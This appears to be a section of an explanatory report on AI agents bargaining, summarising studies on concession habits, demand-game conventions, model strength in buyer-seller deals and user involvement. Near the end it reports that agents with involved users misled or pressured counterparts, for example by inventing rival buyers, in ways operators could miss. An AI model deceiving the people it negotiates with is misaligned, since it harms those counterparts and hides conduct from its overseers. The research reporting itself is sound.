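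Both language models date from 2024, and more recent models vary widely. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games between fifteen agents. In each game, one agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, while the other tried to persuade it to give some away for a good cause. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much changed hands, and which agent asked explained only 2%. Without the firmest holders and two models the researchers trained themselves, the figures were 22% and 4%.

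A holder's first concession was a good guide to how the game would end.

| First concession | Games in which the holder gave away everything |
|---|---|
| $5 or less | 4% |
| $25 to $50 | 80% |
| More than $50 | 95% |

A large first concession does not necessarily cause the later ones, since a compliant agent will probably make both. Training experiments are stronger evidence that the habit of conceding can change. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant always did the persuading. When the model was then the holder, the party with the money, it gave away 84% of it, up from 12% before training. Training another small model to imitate two very firm holders cut its losses from 95% to 1%.

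A firm that trains an agent to sell could thus unintentionally make it much easier to exploit. The game tests bargaining only partly, because the asker had nothing to offer in return. A holder lost nothing by refusing, whereas a party that insists on 6 in the demand game risks losing the 4 it could have had.

### What an accommodating start does to the convention

In the demand game, accepting nearly any offer amounts to demanding Low. Suppose that only the 4/6 split is possible, and that 80% of AI agents and half of the people they deal with start by demanding Low. Demanding High yields more on average than demanding Low only when more than two-thirds of the other side demands Low. People therefore do better by demanding High and agents by demanding Low, so people end up with 6 however fast either side adapts.

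Learning speed can matter if the split is 1/9, because both sides begin by moving towards High. The agents start further behind, so they overtake people only if they are more than about 3.2 times as responsive, according to the equation for the boundary between the two basins. If agents and people learn equally fast, agents pass that threshold only when they make up less than about 24% of the population. Rapid learning can therefore undo an accommodating start when the possible split is very unequal, but it happens too late to do so in the 4/6 game.

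The equal split offers the agents some protection. If 80% of agents demand 4 and the rest demand 5, a person averages 4.8 by demanding 6 and 5 by demanding 5. People therefore have a reason to settle for half, and agents that meet enough such people will learn to demand half too. But once more than five in six agents demand 4, people average more by demanding 6. This could easily happen if the agents are copies of a single accommodating model.

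People's lower offers to AI and a model's readiness to accept them would both favor people. The lower offers make High demands more common among people, and the model's acceptance means that those demands succeed.

Some models divide resources equally more often than others. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, both sides asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 15.9% of rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 10.7% with GPT-5 Mini. A market's starting point may therefore depend on which model its operators choose.

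### Agents that bargain for users

When both sides use agents, the side with the weaker model can get a smaller share of the gains. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had buying and selling agents haggle over real products such as electronics and cars. They compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which a weaker model took one side. Sellers with a weaker agent earned 9.5% less on average, and buyers with one paid roughly 2% more.

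The buying agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the budget where they bargained least than at the one where they bargained most. Some agents revealed their budget and then accepted more than the listed price. This behavior could disadvantage wealthy users in particular, since sellers would learn to ask them for more.

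In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who each had a $100 budget and could not intervene once trading began. In two of four parallel markets, each person's agent ran on a randomly assigned model, either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. The median price was $12. In a sale between the same two people, a broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

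Participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Users who think a bad deal was fair have little reason to switch agents, so an unequal convention could last even when many better agents are available.

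Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the chance of a sale or, after accounting for the asking price, to what people paid or received. Letting the agent consult its user during the negotiation may help more. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a user, played by another language model. Across seven games and eight models, the side with a user earned 13.7% more on average.

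| User's involvement | Change in payout |
|---|---|
| Answers questions throughout | +13.7% |
| Gives guidance only at the start | +7.0% |
| Sends only a neutral set reply | −0.3% |

In the game of splitting $100, agents with an involved user received payouts 25.9% higher. The mere presence of a user had no effect on payouts, so the gain came from what the user contributed. Agents with an involved user also made more demanding opening offers on average, and more demanding openings were associated with higher payouts. Unless the user's involvement prevents a failed deal, the gain comes out of the other side's share, so it would probably shrink if both sides had involved users. Involvement made no significant difference in two games where the parties could gain by trading different items.

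User involvement also roughly doubled the rate at which agents misled or improperly pressured the other side, for example by inventing rival buyers. These tactics were not associated with higher payouts, so an operator who looked only at results would miss them.

An agent's generosity can also benefit the people it deals with. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people access to AI help in the chip-trading game. In one version, players could let an AI delegate take their turn, and the others could not see whether a person or an AI had made a proposal. Groups without AI achieved 54% of the maximum total gain. Access to delegates raised this by about 8 percentage points, although the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players who did not use the delegate gained 21.6% more when others did.

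In this study, a good proposal could make both partners better off, which is impossible when two parties divide a fixed 10. Because the labels were hidden, nobody could offer less to a partner for using AI. Only 19% of participants said they would choose the delegate again, while 44% preferred an adviser whose suggestions they could change. People with an adviser often changed or ignored its proposals, and their groups gained no more than groups without AI.
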